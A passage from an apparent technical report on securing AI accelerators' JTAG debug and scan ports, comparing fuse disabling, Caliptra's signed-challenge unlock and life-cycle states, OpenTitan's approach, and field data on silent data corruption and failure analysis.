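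The case for disabling the port also depends on what the owner does with failed modules. A company that destroys them because they have held valuable weights loses little by closing the port, since it never sends them back for analysis. A company that runs tens of thousands of accelerators in its own guarded buildings and returns faulty ones to the maker loses much more, and faces less risk of outsiders physically connecting to the port.

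Permanently disabling the port is a poor fit for a new chip design, because engineers are still finding its faults. Each chip has its own fuses, so a maker can leave debugging available on early units and disable it on later ones. It can also keep some units with working ports from each batch in its own laboratory. These units help engineers reproduce a design error that affects every chip, but they don't help them find a defect in one chip that failed in a customer's server.

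If an operator needs to repair boards but never needs to debug a processor in the field, closing the debug path and internal scan while keeping boundary scan is the better compromise. If the operator replaces whole modules instead, boundary scan has no use after the factory, and the maker can close it too.

Either way, the buyer needs to know that the maker locked the setting and covered every route to the memory, including a second JTAG connection if the module has one. A buyer can check part of this by attaching a test tool to a sample module, where a fully closed port should return at most an identification code. The buyer has to ask the maker about the shadow registers, the scan chains and the memory's own test ports, because an unresponsive JTAG port doesn't show whether they are closed.

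## The case for a locked port that a signed request can reopen

Permanently disabling the JTAG port shuts out the maker's failure analysts as well as thieves. Authenticated unlock keeps the port locked until a requester proves they have permission to open it, and it can limit each unlock to one chip and one kind of access.

Makers need debug access even on chips built for security. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies an open-source root of trust (the on-chip hardware and fixed code that checks firmware and holds the device's identity keys) for data-center chips. It includes security states that "grant full invasive capabilities to an external operator" for debugging or field analysis. A maker who provides no official way in may end up with an unofficial one that requires no authentication, such as a batch of units with open ports or an undocumented command.

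### From passwords to signatures

The simplest lock is a password. The chip compares what the requester sends with a value in its fuses and opens the port if they match. The password travels over the JTAG wires, where a hostile chip on the same chain or a hidden recorder can copy it. An attacker can then use the copy to open every chip that has the same password. Some designs store only a hash of the password, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the original. This makes reading the fuses useless to an attacker, but a recorded password still works.

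A separate secret for each chip limits the damage from a leak. NXP's i.MX 6 processors have a Secure JTAG mode in which the chip sends out its identifying number and opens the port if the reply matches a 56-bit secret stored in its fuses. Trying every possible reply at 50 MHz would take more than 2,500 years, even counting only the data bits. But the identifying number and the correct reply never change, so anyone who records the reply can reopen that chip. The maker also has to guard a database of the secrets.

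Digital signatures remove the need for that database. The signer keeps a private key, and the chip checks signatures with the matching public key, which doesn't have to be secret. Texas Instruments uses this method on some of its processors. The requester submits a signed certificate that specifies the target chip's unique number and the access granted. The certificate therefore won't work on another chip, and the maker can give a contractor less access than its own engineers. Anyone who keeps a copy can use it on the same chip again, unless the certificate also includes something the chip has just generated.

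Arm's design for authenticated debugging combines certificates with a challenge-response check. The chip sends a random number, and the requester signs it with a private key. The certificate lists that key's permissions. A recorded reply fails later because the chip picks a new number for each request.

A large enough quantum computer could still forge the signature by working out the elliptic-curve (ECC) private key from the public one. Newer signature schemes resist the known quantum attacks, but cryptographers have studied them for less time. A hybrid lock requires one signature of each kind, so a forger has to break both. The maker can't replace a lock built into a chip's fixed code and fuses, which is a good reason to include both from the start. The quantum-resistant signature adds nothing if the owner destroys the accelerator before such computers exist.

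| Type of unlock | What the requester needs | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed password | The password | One recording may open every chip |
| Secret for each chip | That chip's secret | A recorded reply works again on the same chip |
| Certificate naming the chip and the access | A certificate from the maker | Anyone with a copy can reuse it on the same chip |
| Certificate and signed fresh challenge | A private key that the maker has approved | Theft of the key, or a future quantum computer |
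| Hybrid signatures on a fresh challenge | Two private keys | Theft of both keys |

All five also depend on the chip checking the reply correctly, even while an attacker disturbs its power supply.

### Who backs Caliptra, and who uses it

Caliptra has the most detailed public design for a hybrid unlock on data-center chips. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia established the project in 2022, according to *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog. According to the project's slides, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the four founders settle major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, so any three can decide.

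Other companies have since joined the work. CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed speakers from Intel, Marvell, Samsung and NXP for the Caliptra sessions at an industry summit in October 2026. One session covered version 2.2, which lets a chip receive its firmware over USB at start-up. The latest release announcement, from October 2025, is for version 2.1 (CHIPS Alliance, 2025).

Evidence that accelerators use Caliptra is much thinner. Caliptra's scope covers data-center GPUs and other accelerators, and after the 2022 announcement SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted that it would go into every data-center chip from the four founders. Bryankel reports "broad adoption" but names no product. AMD's MI400 GPU announcement, in StorageNewsletter's *AMD Launches AMD Instinct MI400 Series GPUs for Frontier AI, HPC* (2026), lists secure boot, hardware-based protections and encrypted links between GPUs, but not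 Caliptra. Rambus, which sells ready-made circuit designs, offers AI chip designers a security block that works beside an unmodified Caliptra core, according to EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust*.

None of these announcements identifies an AI accelerator with Caliptra inside, so although the design is good evidence of what the leading chip companies consider a sound lock, we can infer little from it about how any accelerator now on sale protects its port. Even a chip with Caliptra may lack the lock, because CHIPS Alliance lists debug unlock as a feature of version 2.0, and many chip projects may have started with version 1.

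A lock requires little circuitry. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, counts 1,640,145 logic gates in the complete Caliptra subsystem, of which the life-cycle controller takes 3,401, or about 0.2 percent. Including its memory, the whole subsystem would need well under a tenth of one percent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. An accelerator that already has a root of trust with signature hardware can add a lock with very little extra circuitry. The harder work is checking the unlock code for mistakes and guarding the signing keys for as long as the chips are in use.

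### The life-cycle states

The lock involves four parts of Caliptra Subsystem 2.1. The Caliptra core holds the root secrets and runs the unlock code. The fuse controller programs and reads the fuses. The life-cycle controller controls which debug and test functions work. The manufacturer control unit (MCU), a small processor, runs the chipmaker's own firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) explains how these parts connect to the chip-level TAP, the JTAG controller for the whole accelerator.

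A pattern of fuses records the chip's life-cycle state. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* sets out the access allowed in each state.

| State | Use | What JTAG reaches | Scan and other DFT functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAW | Blank chip | Life-cycle controller only | Off |
| TEST_UNLOCKED | Factory testing | Life-cycle controller, chip-level TAP, MCU, Caliptra core | On for the whole chip |
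| TEST_LOCKED | Protection in transit | Life-cycle controller only | Off |
| MANUF | Programming keys and identity | Life-cycle controller, chip-level TAP | Off |
| PROD | Normal service | Life-cycle controller only | Off |
| PROD_END | Normal service, with no return mode | Life-cycle controller only | Off |
| RMA | Analysis of a returned chip | Life-cycle controller, chip-level TAP, MCU, Caliptra core | On for the whole chip |
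| SCRAP | Retired chip | Life-cycle controller only | Off |

The test states come in versions numbered 0 to 7, so a maker can lock a chip before shipping it to another test site and unlock it on arrival. This protects the chip in transit, when a port still waiting for its fuse to be blown would be open. A chip in the TEST_LOCKED state can do no more than a blank one, and it can be unlocked only with the right token, a 16-byte value that works like a password.

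The life-cycle controller has its own TAP, which works in every state. A maker can use it to read the state of a dead chip or submit a token. A locked port under Caliptra therefore still responds to a test tool, unlike one whose fuse holds the TAP controller in reset.

In PROD, the chip-level TAP is off, so if an accelerator's boundary scan runs through it, the board factory must either finish its solder tests while the chip is in MANUF or obtain a signed unlock. CHIPS Alliance leaves much of the wiring between the pins and the TAPs to the chip's designer, who could keep boundary scan on a separate path.

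### Why the states only go forward

The one-way order keeps full test access away from the root secrets. The most important is the Unique Device Secret (UDS), from which Caliptra derives the chip's identity keys. The factory programs the fuse value the UDS comes from during MANUF, when scan is already off. During TEST_UNLOCKED, when scan is on, the chip has no identity secrets yet. If an attacker could return a working chip to TEST_UNLOCKED, scan would be on again with those secrets in the chip.

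The chip cannot return to an earlier state by ordinary means, because each step sets more fuses and no command can clear them. An attacker who set extra fuses would probably produce a pattern that matches no state. The controller treats such a pattern as INVALID, which disables the chip as thoroughly as SCRAP does.

Most moves between states require a token. The factory programs the tokens during TEST_UNLOCKED, and software can't read them afterwards. The token for leaving RAW is an exception, because the designer builds it into the circuitry and every device shares it. After each move, the controller turns off all its outputs until the chip restarts, so nobody can use the old state's permissions together with the new one's.

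A chip can go to SCRAP from any state without a token, but someone has to assert a dedicated pin, which the specification treats as evidence of physical presence. The chip then erases the secrets in its fuses, so an owner can permanently destroy a retired accelerator's identity. A saboteur with access to the pin could destroy a working accelerator the same way, although someone who can touch the board has simpler ways to do that.

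### Unlocking a chip in service

A chip in PROD can open its port temporarily without leaving that state. Before the chip ships, the factory programs up to eight SHA-384 hashes into its fuses, one for each debug level. Each 48-byte hash is computed from an ECC public key and a post-quantum public key. Eight hashes take 384 bytes of fuses, while the keys themselves would take 21,504.

The unlock then works like this.

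1. The engineer asserts the debug-intent pin and starts the chip. Without this signal at start-up, the chip refuses to enter debug mode for as long as it runs.
2. Caliptra's hardware erases its working copies of the UDS and of the field entropy, extra random values that the owner can add after manufacture. No debug interface has opened at this point.
3. The engineer sets a request bit through the Caliptra TAP, which the pin makes reachable, and lets the start-up continue. Caliptra's ROM, its unchangeable start-up code, opens a mailbox for messages.
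4. The engineer sends an 8-byte request that contains the wanted debug level.
5. The chip replies with 84 bytes, which include its own 32-byte identifier and a new 48-byte random challenge.
6. Whoever holds the private keys signs the challenge twice, once with ECC on the P-384 curve and once with ML-DSA-87, a post-quantum scheme that the US standards agency NIST has approved. The engineer sends the 7,500-byte reply to the chip.
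7. The ROM hashes the two public keys in the reply, compares the result with the stored hash for the requested level, and then uses the keys to check both signatures.
8. If everything matches, the ROM records the granted level in a register, and the accelerator's own circuits open whatever the maker has assigned to that level.

Caliptra's runtime firmware can also handle the exchange after start-up, but only if the debug-intent pin was active before the chip came out of reset. Malicious software therefore can't start an unlock on a chip that booted normally. This protection is weaker on an accelerator module whose board lets the BMC drive the pin and restart the chip. An intruder on the management network can then start an unlock, but must still pass the signature check to complete it.

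The debug levels let a maker separate kinds of access. The lowest level opens Caliptra and the MCU, and CHIPS Alliance leaves the others to the chip's designer. An accelerator maker could use one level for error registers and another for the memory bus to HBM, with different keys for each. Caliptra doesn't require this split, so a buyer who learns that a chip has "authenticated debug" still doesn't know whether a routine unlock exposes the memory.

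The level also determines which key hash the ROM checks. For level 3, the ROM skips the first two hashes, or 96 bytes, and reads the next 48. A contractor whose keys match the level 2 hash therefore can't get in by changing the request to level 3, unless the maker has used the same keys for both levels.

At start-up, the MCU copies the hashes from the fuses into registers, which the ROM reads for the comparison. The maker has to prevent later firmware from changing those registers, or an intruder could substitute the hash of their own keys. Shadow registers pose the same risk to a port with a blown fuse.

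### The 7,500-byte reply

The reply has nine fields, and almost all of its length comes from the post-quantum key and signature.

| Field | Bytes | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 | Acceptance of a message of the wrong size |
| Device identifier | 32 | Use of the reply on another chip |
| Debug level | 1 | A different level from the one requested |
| Reserved | 3 | Nothing; it fills out a four-byte word |
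| Challenge | 48 | Replay of an earlier reply |
| ECC public key | 96 | With the stored hash, use of an attacker's own key |
| ML-DSA public key | 2,592 | With the stored hash, use of an attacker's own key |
| ECC signature | 96 | Forgery if ML-DSA turns out to be weak |
| ML-DSA signature | 4,628 | Forgery with a quantum computer |
| **Total** | **7,500** | |

The length field contains 0x753, or 1,875 in decimal, because Caliptra counts the reply's 7,500 bytes in four-byte words. An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes long, so its field includes one padding byte to fill the last word. Without the two ML-DSA fields, the reply would be 280 bytes. The extra length hardly matters, since the whole reply passes through a 50 MHz JTAG port in 1.2 milliseconds.

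The challenge is the main protection against reuse, because each attempt gets a new 384-bit random number and a recorded reply won't match the next one, on the same chip or any other. The signer uses the device identifier to see which accelerator the request is for, since the random number alone doesn't identify it. The maker can then check that the chip belongs to the customer who is asking, and can keep a record of every chip it has opened.

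According to CHIPS Alliance, both signatures cover the challenge message, which contains the identifier and the random number but not the debug level. If that description is exact, the separate key hash for each level is what prevents someone from altering the level in transit. A maker who uses the same pair of keys for several levels to simplify administration would weaken this protection.

The factory programs the debug-key hashes in MANUF and locks them. The reference fuse layout has space to revoke firmware-signing keys but not debug keys. Unless the chip's designer adds a way to revoke debug keys, a stolen pair remains valid on chips already in the field.

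### Erasing the secrets first

Caliptra erases its root secrets as soon as it detects the debug-intent pin, long before it checks a signature. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the signature check, or bypasses it with a well-timed voltage pulse, opens a root of trust that no longer holds the device's identity. Engineers don't need the root secrets to find a hardware fault, so erasing them early hardly hinders legitimate debugging.

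The hardware specification describes the erased secrets as "irreversibly destroyed" in one passage and "temporarily zeroized" in another. Temporary erasure fits the rest of the design better, because the fuse controller keeps the secrets in registers that it fills from the fuses, and CHIPS Alliance describes erasing the fuses themselves only for SCRAP. An accelerator should therefore recover its identity when it next starts with the pin inactive, and can go back into service after a debugging session.

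The erasure also makes it harder to misuse an unlocked chip. A dishonest technician might unlock an accelerator, leave the port open and let the operator load a model onto it. Without the UDS, the chip can't produce its usual identity keys, so the erasure should alert the operator, but only if they check the chip's identity before loading the model.

Caliptra doesn't erase the model weights, which belong to the accelerator rather than its root of trust. CHIPS Alliance requires the subsystem to signal the rest of the chip when someone intends to enable debugging, so that the chip can wipe its own secrets. The accelerator's designer has to make the chip respond by clearing HBM and any keys stored outside Caliptra. The subsystem normally reads the debug-intent pin only at a cold boot, when it starts from a powered-off state, and the loss of power would already have cleared HBM. But if a designer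 let the root of trust restart while the memory stayed powered, the weights would still be there when the port opened unless the chip had wiped them.

### The simpler unlock in the factory

During MANUF, a separate unlock uses a token instead of signatures. The tester asserts the same debug-intent pin, which triggers the same erasure, and sends the token through the TAP. The ROM computes the token's SHA-512 hash and compares it with a 64-byte value in the fuses. The comparison always takes the same time, so an attacker can't work out the answer piece by piece from how quickly the chip rejects a guess. The chip stays in MANUF throughout.

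This is the hashed password method from the start of the section, and it has the same weakness. The token passes over the wires in full, so a dishonest factory worker who records it can reuse it on the same chip, or on every chip if the maker uses the same token for all of them. CHIPS Alliance accepts this risk because the chip is still in an authorized company's building, where a simpler procedure matters more. The risk also ends when the chip moves to PROD, since the token doesn't unlock a production chip.

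The argument is weaker for a module factory that the chipmaker doesn't control. A maker who sends chips there in MANUF relies on that factory's staff to keep the token secret, and the chip-level TAP is normally open in MANUF even without the token. Moving the chips to PROD before they leave the packaging plant avoids the problem but makes board testing harder.

### Return mode and PROD_END

A signed unlock gives failure analysts debug access and, if the designer allows it, scan access to the accelerator outside Caliptra, but it leaves Caliptra's own scan chains off. For full test access, the maker has to move the chip to the RMA state, which requires the RMA token and a pin that proves physical presence. Caliptra clears the UDS and field entropy on entry, and the chip can't return to PROD.

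PROD_END is for owners who want to rule this out. It works like PROD, except that the chip can never enter RMA and can move only to SCRAP. The maker can no longer fully analyze a failed chip, but nobody can open the chip with a stolen or misused RMA token. The provisioning guide presents PROD_END as an alternative to PROD at the end of manufacturing, but also describes it, together with RMA, as the end of a chip's working life. According to the hardware specification, a PROD_END chip can run normally.

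The CHIPS Alliance hardware specification lists PROD_END alongside PROD as a state in which the signed unlock works, although the name suggests a port that is closed for good. A passage on optional test functions limits those functions to PROD, but the table of signals allows them in both states. The provisioning guide's table shows an unlocked version of PROD but none of PROD_END. A chip built to the unlock protocol as written can never enter return mode from PROD_END, but its port still opens for a signed request.

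An owner who wants no debug access at all must therefore ask for more than PROD_END. The maker could leave the debug-key hashes blank, so that no known key should match them, and lock that part of the fuses. A buyer who wants diagnosis without full test access may prefer the existing combination, because opening the port requires fresh signatures each time and still leaves Caliptra's scan chains off.

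### OpenTitan's objection

OpenTitan, an open-source root-of-trust project whose life-cycle controller Caliptra reuses, does not allow debug unlock on a chip in service. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* calls it "too dangerous a functionality to exist in PROD", because an outsider could take over the device without its processor detecting it. OpenTitan says a sound version would need a signed fresh challenge and limits on session length and the number of restarts. The chip would have to track those limits in permanent memory.

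Caliptra's unlock uses the signed fresh challenge, but its published steps include no timer and no count of restarts. It relies on the pin and on a register that holds the granted level and should lose its contents when the power goes off. An accelerator in a data center may run for months without a power cut, so a session that an engineer forgets to close could last just as long. A maker could add a timer at little cost, and a buyer could sensibly require one.

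OpenTitan has a return mode (RMA). To put a chip into it, the maker needs a token unique to that chip, and the hardware first erases everything the owner has stored in flash. The chip's keys also depend on its life-cycle state, so a chip in RMA can't re-create the keys it had in production (PROD). This prevents even the maker from using return mode to decrypt the owner's data or impersonate the owner's device.

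This protects the owner better than Caliptra's token and pin alone, and an accelerator maker could adopt the same features. But return mode is a poor substitute for a temporary unlock, because the chip can't be put back into service afterwards. An operator who suspects a firmware error wouldn't want to write off an expensive accelerator to investigate it, though losing a small security chip that way costs little. Accelerators also have much more to debug than a root of trust, so a temporary unlock is easier to justify on them.

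Caliptra's protection also makes failures harder to diagnose. An accelerator that fails in service has normally started with the debug-intent pin inactive, so an engineer has to restart it before requesting an unlock. The restart may erase the register and memory contents that would have explained the failure. If the engineer can trigger the fault again, they can examine it with the port open, but a fault that appears once in several weeks may leave nothing to examine.

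## The case for keeping test access for diagnosis and failure analysis

When an accelerator starts computing wrongly, the evidence of the cause may be inside the chip. Some test engineers see a locked port as a reliability problem, because if the maker can't get at that evidence, the same defect may keep appearing in later chips.

Alan Sguigna makes the clearest case for keeping test access in *Mitigating JTAG as an Attack Surface* (2019), a paper for an IEEE conference on automatic testing. Sguigna, who works for the JTAG tool vendor ASSET InterTech, accepts that an unprotected port is dangerous, but calls JTAG "indispensable for all aspects of test and debug" and prefers locks to fuses. Engineers now use the port inside working systems, partly to investigate failures that a repair shop can't reproduce.

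Operators of large fleets want access to the test circuits, and JTAG is only one way to get it. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's experience with defective chips. It calls for quicker diagnosis and for scan tests that run in the data center without an external tester, but not for an open JTAG port.

### What the test circuits can find

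Boundary scan finds faults between chips, such as cracked solder joints hidden under an accelerator's package. A crack may open only when the board heats up. A version of the test that uses only the SAMPLE instruction doesn't disturb the chip. If an input changes between two samples, its connection is intact. A reader commenting on ASSET InterTech's blog suggests fusing off the more sensitive registers and keeping this function for failures that nobody can reproduce. This version can't check an input that stays constant, or the connections between the accelerator and its HBM, which are inside the package.

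Engineers can use internal scan to locate a defect inside the die. Diagnosis software works backwards from the flip-flops that captured wrong values. Suppose one test pattern gives a wrong value in flip-flop A, which depends on 400 logic gates, and in flip-flop B, which depends on 300. If the chip has a single defect, it must be in one of the gates that feed both, and there may be only 25 of those. The software simulates a fault at each of the 25 and drops those that would have caused errors the tester didn't record. A few more patterns may cut the list to two or three gates. Chip factories use this method to find out why dies fail and to raise the share that work.

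In-system tests run on the finished machine and catch chips that pass factory tests but compute wrongly. They can last for hours, while chipmakers consider more than several minutes of factory testing per chip impractical, according to Mitra and colleagues. They also test the chip at the voltage and temperature it will run at.

### Following a fault into the silicon

Failure analysts first reproduce the fault by running the program that failed, or the maker's test patterns, while varying the voltage, clock speed and temperature until the chip fails repeatedly.

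Failure analysts use electrical tests to narrow down a fault's location. An Nvidia H100 die covers 814 square millimeters, or about eight million squares measuring 10 by 10 micrometers, and a defect may fit inside one of them. Scan diagnosis reduces the search to a few candidate gates, and debug access can show which registers hold wrong values.

The analysts look at the silicon only after that. Sensitive cameras can pick up heat or faint light from a damaged transistor, and a laser can read signals through the back of the die. Attackers can use the same instruments. Many of these methods need the chip to repeat the failing test while the instrument collects data. Finally, the analysts cut into the suspect spot with an ion beam and photograph it with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip.

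| Step | What the analysts use | What happens if all test access is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Check the board | Boundary scan | They have to X-ray the joints or swap parts |
| Reproduce the fault | The failing program or scan patterns | They can run the program but not the patterns |
| Narrow it electrically | Scan chains and debug reads | They can use only what software reports |
| Image the die | Cameras and lasers | The instruments work, but the analysts have a larger area to search and can't repeat a scan pattern |
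| Open the die | Ion beam and electron microscope | They may cut in the wrong place |

Locking the test ports most hinders the step of narrowing down where a fault is. Software tests can still provide some of this information. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes running matrix multiplications in several number formats on four faulty GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. One failed only on 32-bit numbers and another only on 64-bit numbers, which points to particular arithmetic units. These results are enough to decide that a GPU needs replacing, but they don't identify the failed transistor or wire, which the maker needs to know to improve its factory tests.

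Scan data is useful mainly to the maker, because diagnosis software needs the chip's full circuit design. An operator therefore loses little by being unable to read the scan chains of a chip in service, as long as the maker can still read them after the chip is returned. A return mode such as Caliptra's RMA state keeps that access available.

### A fault that disappears when the port opens

If unlocking the debug port requires a restart, as it does with Caliptra, the restart can erase evidence in memory. It also lets the chip cool and resets its internal state, so the fault may not come back. If the fault appeared while the chip was processing encrypted data, the owner has to load that data again with new keys, so different bits pass through the encryption circuits.

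These details matter because many faults depend on the exact data and conditions. Zheng and colleagues found one GPU that got 32-bit multiplications wrong only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. When they added software to record intermediate results, the error rate on two defective GPUs fell and new errors appeared, which they attribute to timing changes inside the chip. They didn't test a JTAG unlock, but a restart changes the chip's state at least as much as the recording software does.

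Across the defective GPUs, the share of replays that gave a wrong result ranged from 100 percent down to one in 100 million. At the lowest rate, an engineer with a single GPU would expect to wait about three years for an error, even if each replay took only a second.

Unlike monitoring software, scan access can read the flip-flops after a failure without slowing the run that led to it. But the snapshot may come too late. Mitra and colleagues note that billions of clock cycles can pass between an error and its first visible effect. On a GPU that is a second or more, and by then the chip has overwritten most of the evidence of the error.

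An open port is therefore most useful for faults that recur, and most manufacturing defects do. Google checked 1 percent of the running time of thousands of training jobs on accelerators known to be defective. The median chip gave 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,100 hours. An engineer who unlocks such a chip can expect to see the fault again, but without the program that triggers it, might wait six weeks.

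Makers can reduce the loss by recording more before the restart. Meta (2025) describes capturing brief faults as "sticky" status values, which stay set so that software can read them after the fault has passed. If a maker kept the registers holding these values powered through an unlock while erasing keys and weights, analysts could still read the recorded errors. The registers should hold only error codes and addresses, since a copy of the failing data could include part of a weight or a key.

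### How often accelerators fail

Most failures in AI clusters are not silent. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 678 unexpected interruptions in a recurring training job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78 percent of them. HBM was the largest single category, with 155 interruptions (22.9 percent). The job still spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on useful training.

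Only 37 of Meta's interruptions, or 5.5 percent, involved silent data corruption (wrong results with no error reported) or invalid numbers, but these were among the hardest to explain. Meta's engineers traced them to seven machines, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 consecutive parameters out of two trillion jumped to enormous values. The engineers used software to find the server that held those parameters, then confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools, without reading anything from the chip's test circuits.

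Memory errors are also common elsewhere. ByteDance attributed 38.9 percent of the failures in clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs to them, according to figures reproduced in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) at the University of Illinois studied 1,056 GPUs over 11.7 million GPU-hours. They found that each H100 had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as each A100, the previous generation. Each H100 had 2.4 times as much memory, which accounts for most of the gap. The exact ratio is uncertain because the H100 figures cover only 146 days and the published rates imply about two dozen errors.

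Operators can usually handle a memory error without JTAG. The GPU detects the error, logs it, and replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare one at the next reset. Cui and colleagues found that such mechanisms dealt with 92 percent of uncorrectable memory errors on the H100s they studied. Recovery can still be slow, and one machine was unavailable for 19 hours. The maker may still want test access to find out why the memory failed.

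The case for test access is strongest for silent data corruption. In ordinary processors, Meta had reported a rate of about one device in a thousand, according to VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors*, and Google and Alibaba described similar problems. Google's more recent figures, which also cover accelerators, are no better. Across 11 computing platforms, between 318 and 1,857 chips per million silently corrupted data. Google estimates that about 5,000 chips per million prove defective over their lifetime, while the industry expects 500 or fewer.

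Factory testing misses most of these chips. On one widely used Google server platform, several days of testing before deployment caught 12 percent of the defective machines. At ByteDance, tests before deployment caught 25 percent of the corrupting GPUs. Another 35 percent showed up within six months, and the remaining 40 percent after about a year.

Google and ByteDance explain the late failures differently. Mitra and colleagues attribute them to manufacturing defects that worsen in service, well before a chip would normally wear out. Zheng and colleagues attribute them to cumulative wear, citing a vendor's analysis that heavy computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Better factory tests could catch more bad chips if Google is right, but operators have to keep testing throughout a chip's life if ByteDance is right. Engineers can settle the question only by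 examining failed chips, and this is one of the test engineers' best arguments for keeping test access.

### What happens to returned chips

Google sends fewer than 10 percent of its defective chips back for detailed analysis, because replacing a chip is cheaper than finding out why it failed. It picks the chips that look most informative, so the results don't represent all failures.

| Result of the vendor's analysis | Share of returned chips |
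|---|---|
| No trouble found | 36% |
| Chip now fails a test it once passed | 29% |
| Vendor found a gap in its tests and closed it | 18% |
| Vendor knows of a gap but has no working test for it | 10% |
| Chip damaged on the way to the vendor's test setup | 7% |

At these rates, an operator with 100,000 accelerators would replace about 500 over their lifetime and send back fewer than 50. At most nine of the returned chips would lead to a new factory test, but each new test protects every later buyer.

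The 36 percent of cases with no trouble found is weaker evidence for open ports than it seems. Mitra and colleagues explain that vendors often rerun their manufacturing tests, which use scan, and the chips pass. So the vendors had test access and still couldn't reproduce the failure, usually because they couldn't run the customer's full workload for technical, logistical and legal reasons. An AI company that won't share its weights with the vendor creates the same problem. Some of the returned chips may also have been healthy, because Google sometimes sends several chips from one failed system.

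Diagnosing an accelerator in its original server would avoid both transport damage and the change of environment. This is the best argument for allowing some form of test access in the data center rather than only in the maker's laboratory, and a temporary unlock would be enough.

Smaller companies also struggle with returns. Exxact, which builds GPU systems, reports in *No Trouble Found RMA* that it couldn't reproduce the customer's problem for 135 return tickets. It doesn't give the total number of returns, so the count doesn't show how common this is. In *Post RMA Repeat Failure*, Exxact advises staff to treat a "no trouble found" result as provisional when the customer's evidence is strong, and to test repaired machines against the original failure.

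Warranty payments give only a rough idea of what failures cost. Nvidia's warranty claims rose from $81 million in 2024 to $894 million in 2025, according to TweakTown, but these figures don't separate data-center chips from gaming cards, and a single bad product can dominate them. Warranty Week (2026) links an earlier rise, from 2009 to 2011, to a recall of defective laptop GPUs.

### Error logs and replay

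When the port is locked, the simplest way to diagnose a fault is to read the GPU's own error messages. Nvidia's GPUs write numbered errors, called Xid messages, to the system log, and Nvidia's *GPU Debug Guidelines* lists the action to take for each common one. Nvidia also supplies diagnostic software that tests the memory, links and processors. According to Nvidia's *DCGM Diagnostics*, the software's longest run takes up to 2.25 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, and it doesn't replace Nvidia's separate field diagnosis tools.

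Logs are good for finding failed memory, broken links and GPUs that have stopped responding. They miss most silent corruption because a chip can't log an error it doesn't detect. Zheng and colleagues found that error counts, clock speeds and temperatures on defective GPUs looked the same as on healthy ones. Nvidia's extended diagnostics caught 30 percent of the confirmed defective GPUs, and a common stress test caught 20 percent.

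A low detection rate could also make faulty chips harder to return. In *Questions*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, an apparent Nvidia employee tells a customer that a log of a failed field diagnostic makes a unit eligible for return. The thread concerns the DGX Spark, a desktop computer, and Nvidia may treat data-center customers differently. If it required such a log from them too, an operator could be left with a GPU that corrupts data but passes every diagnostic.

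ByteDance finds faulty GPUs by replaying the work that failed. Its SDCHunter system runs two copies of the training job on the same data and compares short fingerprints of their results. When the fingerprints differ, SDCHunter removes the suspect group of machines so that training can resume. It then compares every intermediate result from that group with those from a healthy group to find the faulty GPU. The method requires a training program that gives identical results on every run, which ByteDance achieved with less than a 0.01 percent change in speed.

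SDCHunter found 40 defective GPUs in production, and each diagnosis took less than an hour instead of several days. It also detected every GPU in a test set of confirmed cases, but that set couldn't include undiscovered defects. It caught 91 percent of the artificial errors that the researchers introduced.

Replay identifies the GPU and often the operation that failed, but not the physical defect. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports a simulation of faults in the logic gates of a production-class GPU, which took more than three million hours of simulator time. Only a minority of the errors flipped a single bit, and the wrong values tended to appear in regular patterns that followed the way the GPU groups its calculations. Engineers might eventually use such patterns to trace a wrong result to a particular unit without reading its scan chains, but the simulation doesn't show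 that anyone can yet do this on a failed chip.

Sensors inside the chip could add to the logs. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability* recommends this kind of monitoring to predict failures before they corrupt data. Sensors that measure signal timing look especially useful, because *Deterministic in-fleet scan test for a cloud computing platform* (Trock, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2024) reports an industry consensus that field errors usually come from timing problems as transistors change with age or operating conditions.

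### Scan tests without an open port

A chip can also run scan tests on itself. The maker stores test patterns in flash or ordinary memory, and circuits on the chip load them into the scan chains and check the results, so no one outside needs to see the contents of the flip-flops. A prototype described by Mitra and colleagues added about 1 percent to the chip's area and power use and slowed it by 3 percent during tests.

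Intel's In-Field Scan is the best-documented example of test access kept after manufacture, though it tests server processors, not AI accelerators. The operator downloads test patterns from Intel, and a software driver loads them. According to a Linux driver patch from Intel's Tony Luck, the processor copies a block of test content to secured memory only after authenticating it. Without that check, an attacker's patterns might leak secrets through the scan chains.

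The Linux kernel documentation's *In-Field Scan* describes a driver that tests one core at a time, taking it out of use for up to 200 milliseconds. Running one batch of tests on every core of a 64-core processor would therefore take up to 13 seconds. The operator gets a status code and one of three results (pass, fail or untested). An additional test on newer processors reuses the factory's test suite and observation points.

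In-Field Scan can show that a core is bad, but it doesn't give an analyst the raw scan data needed to locate the defect. It also doesn't test memory or the links between chips. Intel notes that some fifth-generation Xeon models don't support it, and that each set of test images works only with a specific version of the chip.

The test patterns also limit what in-field tests can detect. Chipmakers choose them to catch simple modeled faults, such as a wire stuck at 0, but real defects often behave differently. Operators can update the patterns as engineers learn more, and engineers learn partly from failure analysis. If makers closed every route into failed chips, in-field tests would improve more slowly.

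Mitra and colleagues list Nvidia's In-System Test among the industrial versions of this approach, but they don't say which Nvidia chips include it. A buyer of accelerators could ask whether it works on the model in question, who signs the test patterns, and whether the results include anything beyond pass or fail.

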